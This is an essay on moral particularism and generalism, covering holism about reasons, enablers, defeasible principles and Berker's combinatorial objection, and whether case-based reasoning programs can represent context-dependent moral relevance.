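# Moral particularism and case-based reasoning: whether moral relevance varies with context, and whether stored cases can represent it

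## Moral reasons, principles and cases

Moral particularism is the view that moral thought and judgement do not depend on a supply of moral principles. Generalism holds that they do depend on principles of some kind. The dispute is about the structure of morality more than its content. Kant and the utilitarians disagree about what makes an action right, but Väyrynen (2023) points out in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that they are all generalists, because they all think general principles can capture the answer.

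Particularists usually start by observing that a feature which counts against an action in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even in the action's favour. If so, judging a new situation by comparing it with earlier ones looks more promising than deducing a verdict from a rule. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to defend particularism, suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples) might show how a person could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini followed this up by training a network on short descriptions of killing and allowing to die. He took a position between particularists and their opponents, concluding that context does affect what a feature contributes, but that modest general standards still describe what the network does.

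### A promise to fix a bike

One of Väyrynen's examples, a promise to fix someone's bike, illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose Ben promises Ann on Thursday, without pressure from anyone, to fix her bike on Saturday. On Saturday, the fact that he promised is a reason for him to fix the bike, meaning that it counts in favour of doing so. A reason has a direction, for or against, which philosophers call its valence (Dancy also says polarity), and a strength. If Ben's daughter breaks her arm that morning, he has a much stronger reason against spending the day on the bike. What he ought to do all things considered, the overall verdict, depends on all the reasons together, and in this case he ought to take her to hospital.

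Ben's promise to Ann still counts even though it was outweighed, so he owes her a call and probably another Saturday. Väyrynen attributes this point to W. D. Ross, whose theory of duty appeared in 1930. On Ross's view, an outweighed consideration stays in force and may leave a duty to compensate or a ground for regret.

In another version of the story, Ben says the same words because Ann's brother has threatened to smash his windows unless he promises. A common judgement about such cases is that the promise gives Ben no reason at all, so he owes Ann nothing if he spends Saturday on the sofa. Whether he owes her anything is a rough test of whether a reason has disappeared or been outweighed. The difference is easy to miss because Ben leaves the bike alone in both versions.

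Context can therefore change what a single feature contributes, as well as whether other features outweigh it. It can change a feature's contribution in three ways.

A reason can become stronger or weaker without changing its valence. The promise to repair Ann's bike matters more if she needs the bike to get to a job interview and less if she has since bought a new bike, but in both cases it counts in favour of the repair.

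In a drop to zero, the feature stops counting, as the promise does under threat.

In a reversal, the feature counts the other way. Promises do not reverse easily, and the examples are strained. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who has promised not to keep his next three promises. If Ben had made that promise, and his promise to Ann came next, having promised to fix the bike might be a reason not to fix it, though one may well answer that the earlier promise is the reason. Dancy's example about the law is less contrived. The fact that an act is illegal is often a reason against it, but it can be a reason for it when someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

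Almost everyone accepts that context can change the strength of a moral reason. The dispute is over whether context can also reduce that strength to zero or turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. An experiment in which context only makes people condemn an act somewhat more or less therefore does not help settle the dispute.

### Conditions that are not reasons

Dancy treats the threat as a disabler, a condition that stops some other feature from counting as a reason, rather than as a reason to leave the bike alone. An enabler is a condition that must hold for a feature to count as a reason, but is not itself that reason. Väyrynen's example is that the thing promised was morally permissible.

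*Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (Vorobej, 2012) takes an argument from Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) in which the premises play different roles. A speaker has freely promised to do something, is able to do it, and has no greater reason not to, so the speaker ought to do it. Only the promise favours the act. The speaker's ability and the absence of force are enablers, not reasons to act, just as being able to fix a bike is no reason to fix one. The premise about greater reasons has another role, because if it is false, the promise still favours the act but no longer settles what to do.

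Two further conditions affect only a reason's strength, not its direction: an intensifier makes it stronger and an attenuator makes it weaker. If someone is in trouble and needs help, that is a reason to help her. The reason is stronger if I am the only other person around, and weaker if the trouble is all her own fault. The longer entry on the debate, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), illustrates nearly all the conditions with a single feature, the funniness of a remark. An appreciative audience enables the funniness to be a reason for making the remark, offensiveness may disable it, and an unduly sombre mood may intensify it.

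Vorobej corrects Dancy's wording. Dancy wrote that in the absence of the enabler the promise would give no reason to act, but if we merely strike the line about ability from the argument, the promise still gives a reason. The reason disappears only if the line is false. This matters for stored cases because a record that omits whether there was a threat differs from a record that there was none, and a program that compares records can easily confuse the two. Vorobej also thinks that the four roles reduce to two, favouring and supplementing, where a supplementing premise is irrelevant alone and alters the force of another. His scheme is simpler, but it groups enablers with intensifiers, which is a drawback here because the two camps disagree about the difference between losing a reason and weakening it.

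Some features seem to be default reasons, which count in a given direction unless something in the context changes this. Väyrynen contrasts pain with the colour of shoelaces. Something must explain why pain is not bad when it isn't, whereas wearing red shoelaces needs an explanation when it is bad, for instance that they are a signal to an accomplice. Particularists have used default reasons to account for general moral knowledge without principles, though philosophers still dispute whether any version of the idea is both plausible and distinctively particularist.

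### Standards, holism and particularism

A principle can serve as a standard that explains why actions are right or wrong, and as a guide that helps people decide what to do. The longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with a stock market analogy. "Buy low and sell high" defines success but is hopeless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice.

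Guarini further divides standards into total and contributory ones. A total standard is an exceptionless rule from which a verdict can be deduced, given the facts. If "Killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did wrong, whatever other facts come to light. A contributory standard specifies only whether a feature counts for or against an act. If "Killing is wrong" is a contributory standard and Jill kills Jack in self-defence, the killing counts against her act and the self-defence counts for it, so the act may be permissible overall. A strong contributory standard also specifies how much the feature counts. Guarini uses the weak form, which specifies only the direction.

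Many writers call total standards absolute and contributory ones pro tanto. Ross used the phrase "prima facie duty" for the contributory kind. He later regretted it because it suggests a duty that exists only at first glance, and he meant duties that remain on a second look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example of a duty that only appears to exist, the duty not to lie in a bluffing game whose rules permit lying.

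The kinds of variation have different implications for contributory standards. The standards in the table each concern one bare feature, such as "having promised counts in favour" or "being illegal counts against".

| What context does to the feature | Example | Strong contributory standard | Weak contributory standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its strength | Ann needs the bike for an interview | Fails | Holds |
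| Drops it to zero | A threat forced the promise | Fails | Holds only if an amount may shrink to nothing |
| Reverses it | Illegality counts in favour of a protest | Fails | Fails |

The row in which the contribution drops to zero is hard to classify. The weak form lets the amount vary, but it is not obvious that a contribution of zero still has a direction.

Atomism about reasons is the claim that a feature that is a reason in one context is a reason with the same valence in every context where it occurs. Holism about reasons is the opposing claim that a feature's valence can change with context, so that a reason in one context may be no reason in another, or a reason on the other side. Both views allow a reason's strength to vary. Because holism claims only that valence can change, a holist may accept that some features in fact have the same valence in every context.

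Holism is a claim about reasons, while particularism is a claim about principles, though *Particularism and Supervenience* records that writers use the word "particularism" for both. Holism can be true without particularism because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. In Väyrynen's example, having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, provided that the promise was informed and uncoerced, that it requires nothing impermissible, that the other person has not cancelled it, and that any further conditions, which the principle leaves blank, are met. Anyone who accepts this principle can agree with the holist about Ben. Kant's moral theory, which is firmly based on principles, may be a historical example. On one reading, the fact that an action would advance someone's happiness counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the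 categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. So even good evidence that relevance varies does not yet show that judgement can do without principles. Much depends on whether anyone could complete the list of conditions in a principle like Väyrynen's.

Particularists reject principles in more than one sense. The boldest say that there are no true moral principles. Dancy's 2004 definition is weaker. It allows that there may be some, but denies that the possibility of moral thought and judgement depends on "a suitable supply of moral principles". A reviewer of *Ethics without Principles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected that, taken literally, this definition makes particularism obviously true and generalism obviously false. Väyrynen's reading avoids the problem by asking whether people could make reliably correct moral judgements without principles. This is a better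 question, and learning machines and stores of cases might have some bearing on it.

Particularists and generalists agree that not every true generalisation is a principle. Nearly everyone accepts that two actions cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds they occur in, also differ in some non-moral way; philosophers call this supervenience. It follows that any action exactly like a right action, in a world exactly like that one, is right too. But a full description of the action and its world would not explain why the action is right, because it would include many irrelevant facts (Väyrynen's example is that the act took place east of Hollywood). Supervenience also gives little help to someone who reasons from cases, because it guarantees the same verdict only where two cases match in every non-moral respect, and real cases never do.

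### Reasoning from earlier cases

Suspicion of exact moral rules goes back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that judgement of particular cases "depends on perception", though scholars disagree about whether he was a particularist. Ross thought that considerations such as promising and gratitude always count in the same direction, which makes him a generalist about contributory standards, but he saw no use in looking for exceptionless rules about what to do overall. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the name casuistry to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, who examined the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory. Some modern scholars rejected the method as open to manipulation, while others have wanted to revive it, for instance in medical ethics, where the reasoning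 starts from paradigm cases. Guarini describes the same kind of reasoning in ethics and law today, in which people start from a source case they agree on and argue from its similarities to a target case they disagree about.

Case-based reasoning, in artificial intelligence, turns this into a procedure. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar earlier case or cases, reuse what they contain, revise the proposed solution, and retain whatever may be useful later. For a moral case, someone first describes the new situation. The program then retrieves similar cases from a case base (a store of decided cases, each with a description and a verdict), compares them with the new one, and decides. Someone checks the decision and revises it if necessary, and the program stores the result.

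A very small case base might hold only Ben's free promise, with the verdict that he ought to keep it, and his forced promise, with the verdict that he need not. In the new case, Carla's landlord remarked that her lease was up for renewal, and just afterwards she promised him that she would paint the stairwell.

Whoever describes a case makes the first judgement of relevance. If the record has fields only for who promised what to whom, the remark about the lease is left out, and no later step in the procedure can recover it. Aamodt and Plaza treat the choice of what to store in a case as a central part of what they call the representation problem.

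Retrieving a stored case requires a measure of similarity that gives some features more weight than others. In Aamodt and Plaza's example, a patient reminds a physician of one she treated two weeks earlier because of the symptoms and not, say, the hair colour. The physician knows that hair colour is irrelevant, but a program has to be given this information or learn it. A person may leave hair colour out of the records or give it little weight, or the program may learn from many diagnoses that it makes no difference. Aamodt and Plaza contrast systems that match cases on surface features with systems that match on meaning, and they say that the latter need extensive general knowledge of the subject to explain why two cases match. In ethics, this requirement is awkward for a particularist, because cases cannot replace general moral knowledge if that knowledge is needed to determine which cases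 are alike.

Comparison raises the question again, because Carla's case lies somewhere between the two stored ones and the issue is whether a hint about a lease is enough like a threat to smash windows. For revision, Aamodt and Plaza suggest testing a solution in the real world or having a teacher evaluate it. A medical treatment can be tested by whether the patient recovers, but no comparable outcome would test a verdict about Carla's stairwell, so the test of a moral verdict is likely to be another moral judgement. Finally, storing a case requires choosing what to keep and which features to file it under.

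Feng and colleagues began with 33 cases to help decide how an AI system should answer requests for legal advice. Before adding more, they held six workshops in which 20 legal experts named the dimensions that affect whether an answer is appropriate. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data, these included whether any users were minors and what kind of data the company collected. A language model then wrote new cases that varied along the experts' dimensions. This method was sensible, but it had no systematic way to include a dimension that no expert thought of.

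A case base need not contain principles. Giving "threat" a field in the record assumes that threats can matter, but it doesn't supply a rule about how they matter. Dancy accepts that experience of other cases shows what to look out for and what sort of relevance a feature can have. The mistake, he says, is to think "it mattered there and so it must matter here". Väyrynen worries that such knowledge is too weak, because it is compatible with either verdict in a new case. A person can look at the case again and see whether a feature matters, but a program that has to return a verdict on Carla needs a way to determine whether the feature matters and which verdict it supports. Its designers must supply that method, or the program must learn it from the stored verdicts.

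Two questions remain. The first is whether a feature's moral relevance varies with context and, if so, whether it can only change in strength or can also disappear or reverse. The second is whether stored cases can represent this variation, or whether the people who choose the features, the similarity measure and the verdicts must already understand it.

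## Arguments over whether a feature's moral force changes with context

According to a TLS review of *Ethics without Principles*, Dancy uses the name "kitchen-scales model" for the view that a moral reason has the same weight whatever other reasons are present, and that the combined weight of several reasons is the sum of their separate weights. He rejects both claims. Most of the debate has been about the first, and in particular about whether context can reduce a reason's weight to nothing or make it count for the opposite side.

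### Dancy's examples

In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy argued mostly by collecting cases. Selim Berker, a Harvard philosopher critical of particularism, lists the best known of them in a seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013). *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program* (Leibowitz 2008) uses two similar cases, a lie in a game and a keen job applicant.

| Feature | Usual contribution | Unusual context | Claimed variation |
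|---|---|---|---|
| The act would give the agent pleasure | Counts for it | Little Joe squishes worms for fun | Reversal |
| The act would cause someone pain | Counts against it | Satan is pained by every right action | Drop to zero |
| I borrowed this book from you | Counts for returning it to you | You had stolen it from the library | Drop to zero |
| My claim would be a lie | Counts against making it | We are playing a game that permits lying | Drop to zero |
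| The applicant really wants the job | Counts for hiring her | The job is guarding prisoners at Abu Ghraib | Reversal |
| I seem to see something red | Counts for believing that something red is there | I have taken a drug that swaps red and blue | Reversal |

In each of these cases, the feature's moral force drops to zero or reverses. An atomist could accept a change in strength alone. The drops to zero are easier to believe than the reversals.

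Dancy thinks Joe's fun is itself a reason against squishing the worms, not just that the worms matter more than the fun. One test is to imagine Joe squishing the same worms without enjoying it, and to ask whether that would be less bad. Many people would say yes. A utilitarian can answer that Joe's pleasure counts in favour of the act, as pleasure always does, and that what repels us is Joe's character. Berker thinks this kind of answer is plausible for a few of Dancy's cases but not for all.

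On Dancy's account, my having borrowed a book that you stole from the library gives me no reason to return it to you. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, retells the story and concludes that giving the book back to the thief is wrong. He groups it with cases in which context reverses a feature's significance. Both may be right about what to do, even though they disagree about the reasons. The library's claim to its book is enough to make returning it to the thief wrong, so the borrowing need not have become a reason against returning it.

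Another difficulty with the keen applicant example is that her eagerness matters because of what else it tells us about her, such as how hard she would work or what she hopes to do to the prisoners. Philosophers call a reason derivative when it counts only because of some further reason, and basic when it does not. The reason in Dancy's repetition example also seems derivative. Having done something before can be a reason to do it again or to do something else. In another of his examples, a journal has already published two articles by the same author on a topic, which is both a reason for the editor to take a third and a reason not to. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, points out that everyone can agree that derivative reasons vary with context. Atomism is a serious position only about basic reasons, so examples of derivative ones do not count against it.

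Some generalists also reply that Dancy's examples show reasons that are outweighed but keep their valence. With promises, we can test this by asking whether anything is still owed afterwards. The test doesn't work for pleasure, because nobody owes Joe an apology for taking his worms away, whether or not his fun had any moral weight. Väyrynen concludes that examples alone cannot settle the dispute, and adds that our judgements about which sort of case we are looking at may be unreliable in predictable ways. This seems right, so a longer list of examples would be of limited help.

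### The comparison with reasons for belief

Since about 2000 Dancy has relied less on examples. He argues that holism is true of reasons for belief, ordinary practical reasons and aesthetic reasons, and that it would be very odd if moral reasons alone worked differently. In aesthetics, for example, a metaphor may be effective in one poem and trite in another. Dancy also doubts that anyone can say which reasons are the moral ones. If no one can, it would be even odder for moral reasons to have a deeply different logic.

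The drug in the last row of the table is Dancy's example about reasons for belief. If I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, seeming to see something red is a reason to believe that nothing red is there. He writes in *Ethics without Principles* that nobody ever thought of denying holism about reasons for belief.

Berker denies that the agreement is so wide. A few epistemologists would say that the red appearance still supports the belief but is outweighed by what I know about the drug. This is not very convincing, because the red look, together with what I know about the drug, is part of my evidence that the thing is blue. Many more would say that the way things seem is not a basic reason for belief, or is only part of one, and then the example has the same weakness as that of the keen applicant. Berker also questions whether colour is typical,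 since it is much less clear that a drug or any other change of context could reverse whatever reason I have to believe that I exist, or that 1 + 2 = 3.

The comparison is therefore weaker than Dancy suggests, though it has some force. Väyrynen allows that if holism were independently plausible for belief, the wish for a unified account of reasons would favour it in ethics too. In his example, an apple's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red only if the lighting is normal and I am not a brain in a vat. Neither condition looks like a reason to believe anything in particular about the apple. If so, enablers also exist outside ethics and are not an ad hoc addition to Dancy's moral theory.

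### Whether anyone stated the full reason

The most important reply to Dancy is that his examples leave out part of the reason. My full reason for returning the book is that I borrowed it from you and you rightfully owned it. If you stole the book, I never had that reason, so it could not change valence. Likewise, Ben's full reason to fix Ann's bike is that he freely made an informed promise to do something permissible. Väyrynen attributes versions of this reply to Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz. Berker thinks most of the dispute depends on it.

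Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, wrote separate halves of a symposium, and Garrett Cullity's half sets out three arguments for enlarging reasons:

- A fact can be a reason for an act only if it is enough to make it the case that there is a reason for the act. Enjoyment is not enough, since some kinds of enjoyment give no reason.
- Raz holds that nothing about value is arbitrary. If enjoyment is a reason here and not there, something must explain the difference, and whatever bears on the evaluation of an act should be among the reasons for or against it.
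- Roger Crisp holds that terms for virtues and vices always explain the variation. Enjoying something is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, and prudence and cruelty, which don't vary, are the ultimate reasons.

The argument from sufficiency closely resembles one in metaphysics about grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts that make it the case. Philosophers who write about grounding often assume that if some facts fully ground another, they guarantee it in every possible circumstance. Berker points out in a handout that Dancy has to deny this. On Dancy's view, Ben's promise fully accounts for his reason to fix the bike, even though in other circumstances he could have made the promise and had no such reason.

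Dancy answers that the absence of a threat is only an enabler, and so is not part of what favours fixing the bike. He denies that a favouring feature and an enabler can always be combined into a larger favouring feature. Berker replies that this does not answer the opponent, who never agreed that there were two separate things to combine.

Dancy also argues that if the reason has to include every enabler, every enabler of an enabler and the absence of every disabler, it may grow until it includes every non-moral fact about the act, or so many that a principle built from it would be useless to anyone deciding what to do. Berker doubts this and says it is difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases. Dancy can make the weaker claim that even if the list does stop, nothing guarantees that it must. But this shows only that reasons do not have to be constant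 by their nature, not that each of them actually changes valence somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry that a very large reason might hardly ever occur twice.

Cullity defends the smaller reason differently, by connecting reasons with explanation. A reason for me to act must be something that could motivate me if I were rational and knew the facts. What motivates me is the explanation I would give myself for what I am doing, and a rational explanation leaves out whatever is normal. Suppose that trees next to a vineyard would keep birds off the grapes if they flowered before the harvest, but they never flower that early. Their failure to flower is not part of the explanation of this year's bird damage, even though flowering would have prevented it. Similarly, I go to the pub because I would enjoy it. I might not go if the enjoyment were cruel, but it does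 not follow that the absence of cruelty is part of my reason for going.

This also gives Cullity an answer to Raz and Crisp. He agrees with Raz that something must explain why malicious enjoyment gives no reason, but he holds that the explanation can be a separate reason against malicious acts, without being part of every reason for an innocent evening out. His answer to Crisp is that people do not act on Crisp's ultimate reasons, since even a prudent person goes to the pub for the enjoyment and not because it is prudent. Cullity's defence is persuasive about the reasons people act on, but less so about what makes an act right, because an explanation of that can include considerations a sensible person would not think to mention.

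Some critics think the distinction between reasons and enablers is unnecessary. Väyrynen's comparison of two principles shows why. On the first, having promised is a reason to act unless there was deception or duress, while on the second, the reason is having made an informed and uncoerced promise. The two principles give the same result in every possible case and differ only in how they explain it. Philosophers have a similar dispute over whether oxygen is a cause of a fire or just a background condition for the match to cause it. In 2016 Ralf Bader argued that the moral distinction marks a real difference and is not just a convenient way of speaking. Even if he is right, nobody could establish the difference by collecting verdicts. On either view, a record of Ben's case needs to mention the threat, and the verdict will be the same.

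### Features that may never vary

Other generalists accept that the moral force of promising and pleasure varies with context but deny that every feature's does. Cruelty and injustice, for example, seem always to count against an act. Particularists disagree about such features. Some limit holism to considerations described in non-moral terms. Others, including Dancy, hold that even virtues such as honesty and considerateness can sometimes make an act worse.

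Examples like cruelty and injustice call for care, because calling an act unjust already involves a moral judgement. It is therefore not very surprising that injustice always counts against an act. Cullity makes a similar point about stealing, which means taking what someone else is entitled to, not just what they happen to have. A person who doubts whether a forced promise binds will also doubt whether breaking it is unjust, so knowing that injustice always counts against an act will not help her decide.

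Cullity therefore looks for a feature whose moral force never varies and that he can describe without moral terms. His example is making others suffer for your own enjoyment. He thinks this always counts against an act, and even that such acts are always wrong. Suppose the only way to save the world is to hurt an evil megalomaniac who deserves it. Perhaps you should hurt him because he deserves it, or to save the world, but it would still be wrong to hurt him for your own enjoyment. Cullity can produce more constant features by including the motive in the description: stealing for enjoyment, annoying someone for enjoyment, or forcing someone to do something in order to feel superior to him.

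Cullity defends weak particularism about reasons, the view that some features described in non-moral terms change valence and others do not. He contrasts it with the view that all such features change valence, and with the still stronger view that features such as cruelty do too. He explains the variation by pointing out that enjoyment, needs, promises and laws have contents, which can be good or bad. A person can enjoy a swim or enjoy someone's humiliation. A law may require drivers to stop at red lights or may serve an evil purpose. He calls such considerations presumptive reasons, his version of default reasons.

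Cullity also gives a general account of what undermines presumptive reasons. A good person recognises several such reasons, including reasons to meet people's needs, to tell them the truth and not to force them against their will. A presumptive reason fails when its content is opposed to one of these. Malicious enjoyment gives no reason because malice is opposed to meeting people's needs, and there is no reason not to lie to a murderer at the door because his end deserves no respect. The account is attractive, but it looks a lot like a principle. Cullity does not claim that his list is complete. If someone could complete it, the result would be a general account of when features count and when they stop counting, which is what a generalist wants.

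In 2000 Dancy conceded that there might be a "privileged few" features whose valence does not change with context, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. He explained that such features are constant because of what they are, not because they are reasons. This preserves holism as a claim about the nature of reasons, but makes it harder to refute and less informative. A holist who accepts some constant features can no longer tell from holism alone whether killing is one of them.

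### Why holism does not rule out principles

Suppose now that Dancy is right about pleasure. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who start from Dancy's own statement of holism in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), have argued that particularism still does not follow. A very simple moral theory is enough to show this:

1. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing that ever gives a reason for or against an act.
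2. Suppose also that pleasure counts for an act when it is not malicious, and against it when it is.
3. Then the valence of pleasure changes with context. Since pleasure is the only source of reasons, every reason behaves as holism requires.
4. But the second supposition is itself a general principle, without exceptions, that covers every case.
5. So holism and an exceptionless moral principle can be true together, and the first does not rule out the second.

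The theory is obviously too simple, but it is meant only to show that variation can follow a rule, and it need not be true to do that. Holism would count against principles if the variation were irregular, but the examples of the worms and the stolen book give no sign that it is, since Dancy can explain what makes the difference in each.

Dancy and Margaret Little, another leading particularist, reply that if holism is true, only a "cosmic accident" would make reasons behave in a way that principles could capture. Another reviewer of *Ethics without Principles* says that accepting holism shifts the burden of proof, so that we need an argument for looking for principles at all. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether a principle would be an accident depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, the principle about pleasure would not be an accident.

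A better particularist reply is that nobody can complete the list of conditions. Cullity's discussion of enjoyment illustrates the problem. Excluding sadistic enjoyment is not enough, because people can also take malicious pleasure that is not sadistic, enjoy the sight of harm without malice, or enjoy destruction that harms nobody. He thinks the only short way to exclude all of these is to use a moral word and say that the enjoyment must be innocuous or permissible. Particularists have a general argument for expecting this, which they call the shapelessness of the moral. They claim that no finite list of non-moral descriptions picks out exactly the acts that are, say, cruel, even though people who understand the word can apply it to new acts.

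So the length of the list depends on whether it can include moral words. If it can, Berker seems right that three or four conditions are enough. Without moral words, the list is much longer, and nobody has completed it even for enjoyment, though this does not prove that it is endless. Anyone who wants to apply the short list, or to program a computer to apply it, therefore needs another way to tell which pleasures are innocuous.

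McKeever and Ridge also argue directly for principles, starting from the fact that people have moral knowledge. As Leibowitz reconstructs the argument, someone who knows that an act is right must have noticed a limited number of relevant features, because human perception is limited. Any act with those features is then right, provided that nothing about the situation explains why they would fail to be reasons and no other moral reasons are present. This generalisation has no exceptions, even if holism is true.

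Leibowitz objects that the hedged generalisation has no exceptions because it claims so little. He compares it with the statement that an act is right if and only if it belongs to the group of all right acts, which is also true and also useless. He thinks the disagreement is about whether any exceptionless principles explain why acts are right or wrong, not about whether such principles exist. McKeever and Ridge go further than the hedged generalisation and argue that practical wisdom requires principles that specify all their conditions. They take practical wisdom to include reliable judgement in a full range of new situations. Mark Schroeder has replied that this assumes too much about how far anyone's practical wisdom extends, and that people regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles.

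Leibowitz proposes that we treat particularism as a research programme, and illustrates the idea with astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, Le Verrier kept the laws and inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune where he had said it would be. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's motion in the same way, but the planet he predicted, Vulcan, does not exist. Both inferences were reasonable, and only further work showed which was correct. A generalist who responds to an exception by looking for a missing condition takes a similar risk.

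Philosophers writing about grounding have also recently debated what principles explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen and David Enoch hold that a principle is part of what makes a particular act wrong, much as a law is part of what makes parking somewhere illegal. Berker argued in 2019 that an act's non-moral features alone make it wrong, and that a principle merely refers to those features. On his view, principles could be true and useful even though no act was wrong because of one. Particularists may prefer this view to Rosen and Enoch's, though Berker offers it as an account of what principles are, not as a reason to give them up.

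### Principles that allow for exceptions

Holism makes it harder in practice to reason from one case to another. Väyrynen warns that even if it was wrong to break a promise in one situation, we cannot simply infer that a promise would count in the same way in another. The risk of a mistaken inference is greatest when the first case is a tidy thought experiment and the second is real life. Several philosophers have looked for generalisations that support such inferences while allowing for exceptions.

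Väyrynen, a generalist, proposes hedged principles, which cover exceptions with a general clause such as "other things equal" instead of listing them all. He argues that the best overall explanation of particular moral facts relies on such principles even if holism is true. The difficulty is to specify the hedge in enough detail to make the principle useful. "Promises count unless something stops them from counting" is certainly true, but Carla can't use it to work out whether her landlord's remark stops a promise from counting.

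Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose defeasible generalisations, which are true of privileged or normal conditions. On their view, "lying is wrong" is like "tigers have stripes", which an albino tiger does not refute. Conditions may not be normal because there is a murderer at the door, or because we are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. In the game, the usual objection to lying is absent rather than outweighed. Applying such a generalisation requires recognising when conditions are normal, which particularists can readily accept because they have always said that moral judgement is a skill. More recently, Ravi Thakral has compared moral principles with a wider range of such generalisations. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't, whereas "in chess, bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions. Moral principles might vary just as much,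 with "stealing is wrong" allowing many more exceptions than "pleasure is good", and "torturing babies just for fun is wrong" allowing none. John Horty uses a logic of defaults to show how general rules of reasoning could govern enablers and disablers.

Richard Holton's half of the symposium defends a position that he calls principled particularism. It depends on the order of two claims that are easy to confuse:

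- There is one finite set of true principles from which, given the non-moral facts, every true moral verdict follows.
- For every true moral verdict, there is some finite set of true principles from which it follows, given the non-moral facts.

Holton accepts that each moral verdict follows from some set of principles, but denies that any one set yields them all. He compares ethics with arithmetic, where Gödel's work shows that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths, even though each truth follows from some set. One can always add the truth itself as an axiom, so the interesting question is whether there is a more informative proof. Holton's principles contain an implicit clause, "that's it", which means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong.

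On this view, principles can justify a verdict but are not much use for finding one, because a person facing a new case does not know in advance which set of principles to start from, or whether "that's it" is true. Holton accepts this limitation. It matters for case-based reasoning, where finding the verdict is the whole task, though his principles might still help someone check a verdict that a program reached another way.

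### Berker's objection

The kitchen-scales model's assumption that the weights of reasons are added together has received less attention than its assumption that those weights are fixed. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that particularists who reject both assumptions no longer have a coherent idea of what a reason is.

Berker describes a three-level picture that particularists share with many of their opponents. Non-moral facts give rise to reasons, each with a valence and a weight, and the reasons together determine which acts are right and which are wrong. Holism is about the step from facts to reasons. For the step from reasons to verdicts, Berker introduces the combinatorial function, which takes all the reasons in a situation and gives the verdict. If reasons determine verdicts, some such function must exist, because a mathematical function can be as irregular as you like.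 Particularists deny that anyone could write it down in a finite formula, and Berker calls this denial non-combinatorialism.

He compares the result with physics. In Newton's theory, the force that one particle exerts on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the forces on a particle add up. If instead the force between two particles could vanish or change direction depending on what other particles were present, and no formula described how the forces combined, it would no longer be clear what it meant to say that one particle was pulling another to the left.

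Berker then goes through four ways of saying what a reason for an act is.

On the isolation conception, a reason is something that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Suppose that lying counts against an act in one case. Then lying would settle the matter against an act whenever nothing else was relevant. This is true whichever case we start from, so lying counts against an act in every case and holism is false.

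On the removal conception, a reason for an act is a feature without which the act would be less right. This test seemed natural for Joe and his worms, but a holist cannot rely on it, because removing one feature may change what the others contribute. In Dancy's example, I do something for a friend, and our friendship is part of what makes the act good. If we were not friends, the act might be even better, because I would be doing it for someone who was not a friend. Dancy still thinks the friendship was a reason for it.

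On the right-making conception, a reason for an act contributes to its being right. Berker uses algebra to explain the problem with this conception. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be numbers representing the reasons that two features provide, positive for a reason in favour of the act and negative for a reason against it, and let *t* be the total support for the act. Suppose *r*₁ = −3 and *r*₂ = 2.

| How the reasons combine | Total | Effect of the reason against |
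|---|---|---|
| *t* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ | −1 | Lowers the total |
| *t* = *r*₁³ + *r*₂ | −25 | Lowers the total |
| *t* = *r*₁² + *r*₂ | 11 | Raises the total |

With squaring, the supposed reason against the act makes it more right, so it is hard to see why we should call it a reason against. Multiplication has a similar problem, because whether a positive *r*₁ raises or lowers the total depends on the sign of *r*₂. For talk of counting for and against to make sense, the function has to be what Berker calls quasi-additive. Each reason must make its own contribution, with reasons in favour always raising the total and reasons against always lowering it. If the function is smooth, this means that ∂*t*/∂*r*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every reason *r*ᵢ. Most possible functions are not quasi-additive, and Berker asks how particularists, who say that we cannot write the function down, could know that it is.

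On the favouring conception, a reason counts in favour of the act itself rather than in favour of its being right. Dancy prefers this because people often go straight from a reason to an act, without thinking about what they ought to do. Berker answers that there must then be a function from reasons to the act they support, and the same problem arises for that function.

Particularists could reply that reasons combine by different quasi-additive rules in different contexts, with no finite account of which rule applies when. Berker points out that a patchwork of quasi-additive rules may not itself be quasi-additive. Suppose the total is *r*₁ + *r*₂, minus 500 whenever *r*₁ is exactly 10. Raising *r*₁ from 9 to 10 then lowers the total by 499. This example does not show that every such patchwork fails to be quasi-additive.

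Particularists could also say that quasi-additivity is part of what "counts in favour" means. Berker replies that if we can know this much about the function from the meaning of words, we might learn more in the same way, until we could write it down. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a few such constraints need not add up to a formula. A cook can know that adding salt never makes a soup less salty without having a formula for how the soup will taste. Particularists do owe an explanation of how they know that the constraint holds, but the charge of incoherence seems too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lechler's 2012 critical discussion of the argument.

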